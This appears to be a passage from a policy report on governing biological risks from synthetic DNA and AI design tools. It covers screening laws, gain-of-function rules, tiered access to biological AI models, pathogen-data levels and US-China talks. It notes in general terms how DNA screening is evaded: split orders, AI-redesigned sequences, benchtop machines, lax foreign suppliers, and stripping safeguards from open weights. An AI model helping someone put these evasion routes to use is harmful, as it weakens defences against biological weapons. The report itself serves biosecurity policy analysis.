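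The supplier also checks the customer. It may confirm that the person works for a real institution, that the delivery address belongs to that institution and that neither the person nor the institution is on a sanctions list. If the sequence is worrying, the supplier has to find out whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A vaccine researcher at a known institute probably does, but a new company with no laboratory probably doesn't.

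An employee with scientific training then follows up anything unclear, for example by asking about the project or calling the university's biosafety officer. The supplier fills the order only if the answers are satisfactory. It should also report a suspicious order to the authorities, because a refused customer can try another company. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the US health department's ASPR, recommends that everyone involved keep records whenever a sequence of concern is transferred.

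None of these checks is foolproof. Berman notes that a malicious customer might work at a respectable institution, and that stricter matching catches more dangerous orders but also produces more false alarms. In some tests, AI-redesigned sequences and orders split between suppliers got past the software. *Benchtop synthesisers* let customers make DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it from a supplier, so they can avoid screening unless the manufacturer builds it into the machine. Governments could allow sales only to licensed customers, but Berman thinks this would severely restrict the market.

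### Screening rules in four jurisdictions

Most suppliers still face no legal requirement to screen. The main national and regional measures had the following status in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening policy of November 2026 | Binding as a funding condition; full force in October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science money, and suppliers who want to sell to them |
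| United States | High-risk research policy of July 2026 | Binding as a funding condition | Federally funded researchers and institutions |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Pending in Congress | Private suppliers as well as those serving federal grantees |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
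| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | No one |
| China | Biosecurity Law of 2021 | Binding, but without national screening guidance | Laboratories, companies and individuals |

**United States.** President Trump's executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework, which relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. The White House issued the replacement 18 months after the order, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who spends federal life-science money on synthetic DNA, RNA or a benchtop synthesiser will have to buy from an approved supplier.

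To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, through an approved screening service. The 2024 framework initially set the threshold at 200 nucleotides. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

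The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening services. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. University administrators will so have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

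In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that the American biologists and biosecurity experts interviewed by the journal *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back these machines but are not required to do so.

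The largest gap in the policy is privately funded work. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A company that sells only to private customers can ignore the policy, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to rely on federal funding.

Congress could close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026, and the House has its own bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress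 ends in early January. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and get the combined bill passed early in the next Congress.

Industry support makes a law more likely but is also a reason for some caution. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and could use the rules to protect their position. Public standards and a choice of cheap screening services would reduce that risk.

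The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would cover the whole EU market, including sales to privately funded customers. Suppliers would have to screen orders and report suspicious transactions, and makers of benchtop machines would have to build screening into them. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. As written, the proposal is stronger than anything in force in the United States, but much will depend on how seriously the 27 national authorities audit suppliers.

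**United Kingdom.** The British guidance is similar in scope, including customer checks and benchtop machines, but suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it. Britain does have a binding law on dangerous pathogens, which since 2001 has required laboratories that hold listed agents to notify the government and accept security requirements. But a supplier of synthetic DNA may never hold a complete pathogen, so this law is no substitute for screening.

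**China.** The Biosecurity Law gives the government broad powers over laboratories and biotechnology, backed by the fines and the ban on private possession of controlled equipment described earlier. Yet Mehta and Hopkins call China the largest market without national guidance on synthesis screening. Two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and attest that they follow its screening rules. A Chinese customer's order may therefore get a careful check or none at all, depending on the supplier.

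### Deciding which experiments to allow

Screening controls the supply of DNA. Some governments also restrict what scientists may do with the pathogens they already have. The hardest cases involve *gain-of-function research*, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of this work is harmless, but people disagree about experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist vaccines. Supporters say these experiments can show which natural viruses to worry about, while critics think the knowledge is not worth the risk of an accident or misuse.

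In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The American government paused funding for some work of this kind in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. An executive order in May 2025 stopped federal support for certain gain-of-function research by foreign organisations and suspended other dangerous work until officials had written a new policy.

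That policy arrived in July 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that it prohibits federal support for defined categories of dangerous gain-of-function research and for international research of concern, and places other life-science research under risk-based oversight. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, described some research as "too risky to pursue" and said that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for reporting on risky work (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

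A flat ban is easier to enforce than case-by-case review, as long as everyone can tell what the ban covers. Chan and colleagues recommend reviewing each project before it starts and again as it proceeds, with precautions proportionate to the risk. Such reviews depend heavily on scientists reporting unexpected results that might stop their own work.

China uses general law for this purpose instead of conditions on grants. Its Biosecurity Law divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or register it. In principle the law covers privately funded laboratories, which the American policy does not, but outsiders struggle to judge how consistently officials apply it.

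The American ban on funding certain foreign research is partly meant to keep risky work from moving abroad, but it can't stop another government or a private donor from funding it. Common definitions would help, since a project that one country forbids may not count as high-risk in another.

### Making standards without a treaty

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2, a standard for DNA suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening synthetic DNA orders. Experts from ISO's member bodies draft its standards and the members vote on them, so no single government has a veto. No country has to adopt the standard, but it can become binding without a diplomatic conference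 if a government refers to it in law or a university requires it in a purchasing contract.

The standard sets out what a supplier should do but does not provide the means to do it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, tries to provide them. NTI announced its launch in 2024. IBBIS offers a screening tool called the Common Mechanism, which experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped to develop. The founders of IBBIS chose Switzerland partly so that other countries would not see it as an extension of one government's system.

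IBBIS also runs a consortium to develop shared screening standards. This is useful because suppliers now use different databases, minimum lengths and rules for when to involve a specialist. As a result, the same order can raise an alarm at one company and pass at another, and the two companies can't easily compare their performance.

The organisation's map of the industry shows how far voluntary standards have to go. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify from public information. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, so the true share is probably higher. But in interviews across 15 African countries, researchers told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening. (Peresson works for IBBIS, and another member of the team works for SecureDNA, which provides screening software, so they have an interest in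 wider adoption.)

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A public list of approved suppliers conflicts with that aim, because anyone can see which companies are missing from it. But honest buyers need such a list, and the problem would shrink as more companies joined.

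Scientists have written common standards for their own conduct too. In 2021 Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The ten principles include obeying the law, assessing risks during research, training staff and taking care over what to publish. They also make institutions partly responsible, so that a junior scientist does not have to object to a risky project alone.

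A university could include the guidelines in employment contracts, or a funder could make them a condition of a grant, so that a breach would have consequences. American and Chinese scientists worked on the guidelines together, so it is a little strange that the American delegation wanted to delete a mention of them from the BWC report in August. Professional cooperation can evidently survive bad relations between governments, but turning the results into official policy is harder.

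### Who makes the unwilling comply?

Common standards mostly restrain people who were willing to follow them anyway. Zakaria and colleagues write that malicious actors do not need to defeat screening systems if they can go around them geographically. If a careful supplier refuses an order, the customer can look for a careless supplier in a country with no rules. The careless supplier may even gain from skipping checks, since it can charge less and deliver faster than a competitor that employs people to check orders.

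Berman supports national laws but for this reason thinks they are not enough. Berman would prefer a binding international agreement that made screening compulsory, but recognises that governments may not be able to negotiate one now. The alternative is for countries with large markets to act without waiting for the rest.

Purchasing conditions are the easiest way to begin. Governments fund much biological research and can refuse to let that money go to suppliers that don't screen. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet the new standards even if its own government has none, but it could apply them only to those customers. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but that the November policy doesn't require it.

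A law covering a whole market would be much stronger. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers would also have to comply to sell there, so Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The EU's Biotech Act would add another large market. Berman points to banking and medicines, where rules that a few influential countries adopted have become worldwide practice.

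The estimate is encouraging, but an attacker can choose a supplier from the other half. Market access is a strong incentive for companies that want to grow internationally, but a small supplier serving local customers has little to lose by staying out. If rich countries demand too much too soon, they may discourage suppliers that would have taken simpler precautions. Zakaria and colleagues therefore suggest that newcomers start with basic sequence checks, customer identification and record-keeping, and add more advanced screening later.

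Assistance is more promising in countries where nobody opposes screening but the government has never considered it. Free software helps, but a supplier in such a country may have no official to call about a suspicious order. Donors could pay for pilot projects that train a few suppliers and the officials who would take their calls, and then help the government write a law that both can follow. The work would be slow, and Resolution 1540's committee can only put donors and governments in touch. Still, this assistance would probably reduce the risk more than refining screening further in countries that already do it well.

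National enforcement has a more basic limit that none of these measures can remove. A government can enforce laws against its citizens and companies, but one running a secret weapons programme will not send inspectors to its own laboratories or report its own orders of DNA. It could still meet every reporting requirement of Resolution 1540 and vigorously prosecute private offenders. Other states can deny it equipment, but a large country with its own biotechnology industry may not need to import any.

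## The case for international rules on access to biological AI

Export controls and synthesis screening apply to physical goods, such as fermenters and DNA. A fifth group would add earlier controls on the AI models that help scientists design biological molecules and on the data that go into those models. The Belfer Center describes AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing as layers of one dual-use technology. Each layer is useful on its own, and together they can turn a digital design into a physical product. Governments already regulate parts of manufacturing, but few have rules for the models or datasets.

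*Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a position paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, takes the boldest version of this view. It argues that DNA screening fails against a capable adversary because it relies on static lists of pathogens, and the adversary can use AI to design something that is not on them. The paper calls existing biosecurity rules, which governments wrote mainly with terrorists and other private actors in mind, "largely obsolete against a sophisticated state adversary".

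The paper therefore proposes limiting access to the most powerful design tools as the main line of defence. An international registry would classify AI models by risk, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, much as export controls restrict dual-use equipment. Most research would stay open. Governments would run the system jointly with other interested parties, and an International Bioscience Response Reserve would give countries fair access in a health emergency.

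Tests with AI-redesigned sequences showed that the criticism of lists is partly right, although developers have been improving the screening software in response. But the paper focuses on the adversary that access rules would be least effective against. A government with its own virologists and AI researchers can train its own model without applying to a registry. The rules make more sense against individuals and small groups, who depend on tools that others have built.

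### Eleven hundred tools in 76 countries

Regulators first need to know which tools exist. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the most thorough survey so far in September 2025. It found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, as Chan and colleagues report, and almost as many were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

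Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives a slightly higher total of 1,131 tools and describes how the researchers found and assessed them. Literature searches found 890, and expert suggestions and a targeted search supplied the rest. The researchers identified 367 that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 for detailed assessment, in eight categories ranging from protein engineering to laboratory automation. They scored each tool on its maturity, availability and potential for misuse.

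RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 AI biological tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber". The other 29 needed no immediate action. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5 percent of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component, and that 61.5 percent of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open.

The survey found no correlation between a tool's capacity for misuse and how open it was. It covered only 57 tools, so it could have missed a weak correlation, but if developers routinely held back their riskier work, the figures should show some sign of it. Scientists seem to decide on release for other reasons, such as a journal's rules or the habits of their field.

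The 57 tools came from 24 countries, so no single government could regulate them all. Many biological AI tools also need only modest computing power and public data. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out that, for this reason, rules for large language models would fit them badly. Export controls on advanced chips may slow a company training a large chatbot, but they will hardly affect a university group with a protein model.

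The survey is a preliminary sorting of tools, and Zakaria recommends urgent hands-on testing of the priority ones. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the survey does not name the 57 tools. Withholding the names is sensible when a list of the most dangerous tools might help someone misuse them, but a science ministry then cannot check whether its own universities made any of them. RAND is now building an observatory that will track new tools continuously. It plans to publish summaries and reserve fuller assessments for "trusted government audiences", so it will have to decide which governments to include.

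### Matching the checks to the risk

*Managed access* means letting only suitable users have a tool. The most detailed proposal is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which NTI published in January. Its restrictions depend on how risky a tool is and how much of it the user gets.

A developer can let users download the whole model, including its *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Users can then remove any safeguards, train the model further and pass it on. The developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and let people send requests through an application programming interface (API), which allows it to watch for odd patterns of use and refuse some requests. Because of this oversight, Carter and Butchello would generally ask less of API users.

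| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus that doctors use in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
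| 4, high | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A user would count as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automatic check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution or group. Someone who needs a reason for access might also show official identification or talk to the provider by video, and point to publications or other evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, the provider would review plans and grant documents and perhaps call a colleague who knows the work. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers use for their riskiest orders, when they often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

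A tool moves up the scale if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many kinds of organism. Developers would mostly rate their own tools, ideally with help from biosecurity experts, whom many can't afford. Two laboratories could easily rate similar tools differently. An international system would need common ratings, because otherwise users would go to whichever developer had rated its tool more leniently.

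Scientists already accept similar arrangements. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires registration with an institutional email address. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an API, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. The company's reasons are partly commercial, which suggests that companies may adopt managed access without much pressure if it also protects their business.

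Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, borrow their approach from banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers. They argue that filters on an AI model's requests and outputs work poorly for biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new molecule will do, and that checking the person is easier. This is a good argument for vetting, but vetting does little to stop a trusted scientist with bad intentions, which is why Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk.

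### Controls on the most sensitive data

Another proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), would restrict some of the data that models learn from. It cites two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left out data on certain viruses. Both then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Several of Bloomfield's co-authors later gave Evo 2 some of the missing ability by training it further on sequences from human viruses, although the improvement was modest. Filtering one model's training data is therefore a weak safeguard as long as anyone can add the missing data through further training.

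Bloomfield and colleagues propose five *Biosecurity Data Levels*. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and would have no restrictions. Level 1 covers basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and users would get managed access with their activity recorded. Level 2 covers data on features such as the ability of animal viruses to jump between species, and users would have to prove their identity. Level 3 covers data on what makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment, and each use would need approval. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than natural ones, with screening before anyone gets access.

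Scientists would use data from the top two levels inside a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer that holds the data. They would send their code to it, and only results that had passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with patient records. Training a large AI model would take far more computing power, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could afford to use.

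The controls would apply only to new data. Older public data would stay open, partly because copies are everywhere. This limits what the scheme can achieve, but new laboratory measurements are expensive and need expert staff, whereas computing and code are easy to get. Securing new data might even help open science, since developers could worry less about releasing a model if the data needed to make it dangerous were hard to get.

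An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the US rules, which would bind private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. These protections are meant to avoid the problems of American committees on human genetic data, which can take months to decide and whose decisions are hard to challenge.

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are more valuable to an AI model than its sequence alone, but they acknowledge that some models already do well with sequences. If that becomes common, the levels will need revising. The scheme could also conflict with the PABS talks in Geneva, where governments want faster sharing of pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but in the first days of an unexplained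 illness nobody may know that the outbreak is significant. A safer rule would lift them as soon as a government notified WHO, and restore them if the alarm proved false.

### Who could run the rules

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves who can use their models. The largest AI companies publish capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards, and some have restricted particular models. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. OpenAI offered its scientific model GPT-Rosalind to a few selected partners that spring, according to *Five Things* (2026).

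Companies can run access schemes for models they host, but they don't have to agree with each other. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The paper proposes letting developers publish weights only after a rigorous assessment has shown that they can manage the risks.

Government AI institutes could make that assessment more independent. Britain's institute, founded in 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The United States launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024, and its members have worked together on testing methods. The institutes have technical staff whom a health ministry or the BWC's support unit would struggle to hire. But they mostly study general-purpose models from large companies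 and have no general power to stop a release. The network's ten founding members also did not include a Chinese institute.

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including help with biological weapons. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that it concentrates on safeguards before release, since a developer can't monitor an open model afterwards. However, a tool that only designs proteins is probably not a general-purpose model, so many of the tools in the survey would not be covered. NTI's *Risky Business* finds that most rich countries' AI strategies also tend to leave out small and narrow models.

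China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, gives guidance on managing risks but does not set up an international licensing system. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mainly Chinese contributors, favours a global system centred on the United Nations and criticises countries that use export controls to seek strategic advantage. The registry proposed in the NeurIPS paper, which is modelled on export controls, would probably meet the same criticism.

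Scientists from both countries have agreed on more than their governments have. In April 2026, leading researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang met at the Royal Society in London for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a statement that appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they proposed limiting the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to "validated users", such as researchers at vetted institutions, until broader defences mature.

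The signatories want authorities to have early access to potentially dangerous systems, under a tiered arrangement like the one for laboratory safety, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. They give the leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, a special responsibility for coordination. For cyberattacks, they call for legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release. They do not ask for the same in biology, where they expect the danger to arrive somewhat later. The omission is strange because they also urge governments to prepare before the capabilities emerge, and a treaty or even a shared regulation would take years to negotiate.

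### Models already on the internet

An access rule cannot restrict a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Users can copy the weights indefinitely, and Özcan and colleagues describe how easily they can remove built-in safeguards. A registry therefore cannot control access to the eight red tools that were fully open.

Supporters reply that these tools become outdated quickly, so rules could still cover their successors. Most of the 57 had appeared within about 18 months of the survey. This argument is fair for tools that depend on new laboratory data, but weaker where a better method and public sequences are enough, because someone can build the successor without anyone's permission.

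General-purpose AI may also make it easier to do without a restricted tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, covers the ability of *agents*, systems that plan and carry out tasks with other software, to create new biological tools. The London statement warns that agents can already help build specialised biological models. If agents become good at this, vetting the users of a particular protein model will achieve little unless the companies that host the agents vet their users too.

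Access rules are therefore best understood as a way to gain time. The London scientists similarly expect filtering the training data of open models to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but do not consider it a lasting solution. A few years' delay would be valuable if governments used it to introduce compulsory DNA screening, better surveillance and faster vaccines. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, suggests that governments might begin with desk-based risk assessments and voluntary guidelines, and prepare society for widespread access. This approach seems right for most of the 1,100 tools, but too relaxed for the few that already cause high concern.

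### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Many of those who would have to apply these rules are academics with a small grant and a few students. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees welcomes NTI's framework but objects that universities reward open code and open weights. It took years to persuade the committees to value open software, and most would not give similar credit for a restricted release. A laboratory would also have to pay for hosting and user checks long after its grant had ended.

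Funders could remove much of this burden. Carter and Butchello want them to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms that would check users for many laboratories. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has already committed to such a platform for its own tools. Journals would also have to change, because many refuse to publish a model unless its code and data are open. They could let reviewers examine the full model in confidence and give other scientists access through a shared platform.

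Tiering might also shut out scientists in poorer countries. An automatic check may flag a researcher at a new institute as suspicious for lacking a well-known name, a long publication list or an official email address. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees asked for flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person to review applications rather than an automatic check. The local government may not be able to vouch for the researcher either. NTI found that only 27 percent of 141 countries in the Global South had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies dealt with biosecurity.

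The usual reply is that open weights are less accessible than they appear. Someone without powerful computers or programming skills can't do much with a downloaded model, but could use the same model through a simple website. An API could therefore bring in more scientists from poor countries than open release does, if it were free or cheap and refused applicants could appeal. Governments that remember the vaccine shortage of 2021 will want these terms in writing, because a provider could withdraw access, perhaps during an epidemic. The NeurIPS paper promises a response reserve but doesn't yet specify who would pay for it or be obliged to contribute.

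### Whose vetting would others accept?

Managed access gives somebody the power to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Carter and Butchello report that American national laboratories have the computers, lawyers and staff to run a platform, but that some foreign scientists might find it difficult to join one under the American government. Some researchers may not want to identify themselves, for fear of losing funding or facing intimidation because of their interests. A Chinese or Russian platform would cause at least as much suspicion elsewhere.

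A single world authority is unlikely, and may be unnecessary. Governments or universities could vet their own scientists to a common standard, and platforms abroad could accept the result, much as border officials accept foreign passports. This would suit large countries with many kinds of institution. Speakers at a February 2026 panel argued that India could not rely on one central authority and should give more power to biosafety officers and other local staff (Digital Watch, *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility*, 2026). A neutral organisation, perhaps based in Switzerland like IBBIS, could audit the vetting and hear appeals.

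A weakness of the passport model is that a government with a secret weapons programme would certify its own weapons scientists. Platforms could refuse certificates from countries they distrusted, but doing so would revive the argument over export denials that has divided the BWC's members for decades.

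## The case for agreement among a few major powers

A sixth group would begin with the governments that matter most and invite everyone else later. The first two would be the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models. Russia, India and the European Union might follow. Some in this group think a worldwide agreement is unachievable, while others think it is possible but would come too late.

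### Three conditions for a deal

Lewis makes the clearest case for agreement among a few major powers. In August 2026, after American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria, Lewis set out what an international agreement on AI would need.

First, governments have to see the same threat. The American and Soviet leaders who negotiated the Cold War arms treaties remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had badly frightened them. AI has not yet given today's leaders a comparable shock. COVID-19 might have been that shock for biology, but Washington and Beijing spent much of the pandemic blaming each other for the virus.

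Second, every party has to agree that the risk needs attention. Lewis judged in August that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China seemed to think it could manage those risks without pausing development. American export controls can't replace China's agreement. An act of Congress would help only if it made American proposals more credible.

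Third, the talks have to be small. Lewis thinks that each additional government makes a meaningful agreement less likely, and that the UN's membership is too diffuse for talks to start there. The United States will be tempted to negotiate with China alone, as it once did with the Soviet Union, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to take part. Lewis would not let company executives join as equals, in case the negotiations turn into seminars. Limiting their role would be difficult with AI, because companies own the models and employ most of the people who understand them.

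Lewis thinks an agreement without China would have limited value, but China might enter talks to slow the United States down. In past talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits on American weapons but not its own.

Lewis also doubts that AI has changed the basic reasons why states avoid biological weapons. These weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because their effects are unpredictable and may reach the attacker's own side. AI can help someone design a more sophisticated weapon without solving either problem. This argument is fairly persuasive for governments, but Lewis goes too far in suggesting that nobody has used such weapons except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

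Lewis's argument is weaker for a small group that doesn't care whom it infects. If it is right about states, the most useful agreement between the United States and China would be to keep dangerous tools away from such groups, and disarming each other would matter less.

### Talking before there is agreement

The Diplomat's *2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio Weapons* (2024) argued that the two countries should begin with AI systems that could help people build biological or chemical weapons, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. This subject is also a more practical starting point than computer chips or military AI, since neither country would have to give up much that it values.

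American and Chinese specialists seem to accept the premise. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial American-Chinese talks on AI and security, discusses a shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing identifies biology and cyberattacks as the two areas that most need attention.

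Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* suggests that government experts exchange methods of *red teaming*, which means trying to make a model do something dangerous in order to find its weaknesses. It cites the Cold War as a precedent, when American and Soviet specialists worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. Because a good test of dangerous biological knowledge may contain some of that knowledge, the experts could compare how they design and score tests without sharing the questions.

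Nathan Paxton's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative on the day Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September 2026, makes a different case for talks. Paxton worries more about what each country might believe of the other than about what either could make. Governments can infer little about a rival's intentions from its dual-use tools, so they judge its laboratories partly by the state of the wider relationship. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst of each other and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

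American politicians and executives have been calling for China to be shut out of advances in AI, while some of them warn that the same technology might end humanity. Paxton fears that Chinese leaders could see this as a threat and revise their judgement of American intentions on biological weapons too. Each country could then mistake the other's defensive work for a threat, a security dilemma that could lead to an arms race. Paxton offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their minds, but talking to them as a precaution would take little effort.

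Lewis and Paxton disagree about whether the two sides must share a view of the threat before they negotiate. Lewis thinks they must, while Paxton thinks they need to talk because they may misread each other. The Cold War partly supports both views. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the superpowers into negotiating, but their officials also learned much about each other's fears during years of talks that produced few written agreements.

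The United States also has a more selfish reason to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said Washington could learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities from the talks. Washington could benefit in this way without signing an agreement, but the same prospect gives Chinese security officials good reason to say little.

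### A common problem with open models

Neither country can recall a model after a developer has published its weights. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that this gives them a common interest, because open models belong to no government and a terrorist could use one against either. (This is Jack Goldsmith of the University of Technology Sydney, not Sherwood-Randall's interviewer.)

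Goldsmith proposes that the United States build a biological intelligence service that works with companies and foreign partners. The service would watch open-source communities and hidden parts of the internet for signs that people are adapting models for harmful purposes. It would work mainly with allies but would not rule out exchanging intelligence with China. Goldsmith also proposes that the United States and its allies agree on common standards for screening the private development of dangerous agents, with shared criteria for assessing and reporting risk, and then invite China to join in good faith.

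The second proposal is easier to carry out than sharing intelligence, because large Chinese DNA suppliers already follow the industry consortium's screening rules. A warning about a particular group may reveal how the sender found the group, and China might suspect that an intelligence service watching programmers was also watching Chinese companies. Monitoring would also miss anyone who downloaded a model and worked on it in private. But a short warning with the source removed could still be useful, and police forces that dislike each other exchange such warnings about ordinary terrorism.

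### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. The last round was in May 2024, under President Biden. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which shows that the two governments can settle a narrow question about AI.

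Few people had expected much from the May meeting. According to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, China had suggested that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, lead the talks. Neither official's ministry specialises in AI or disease.

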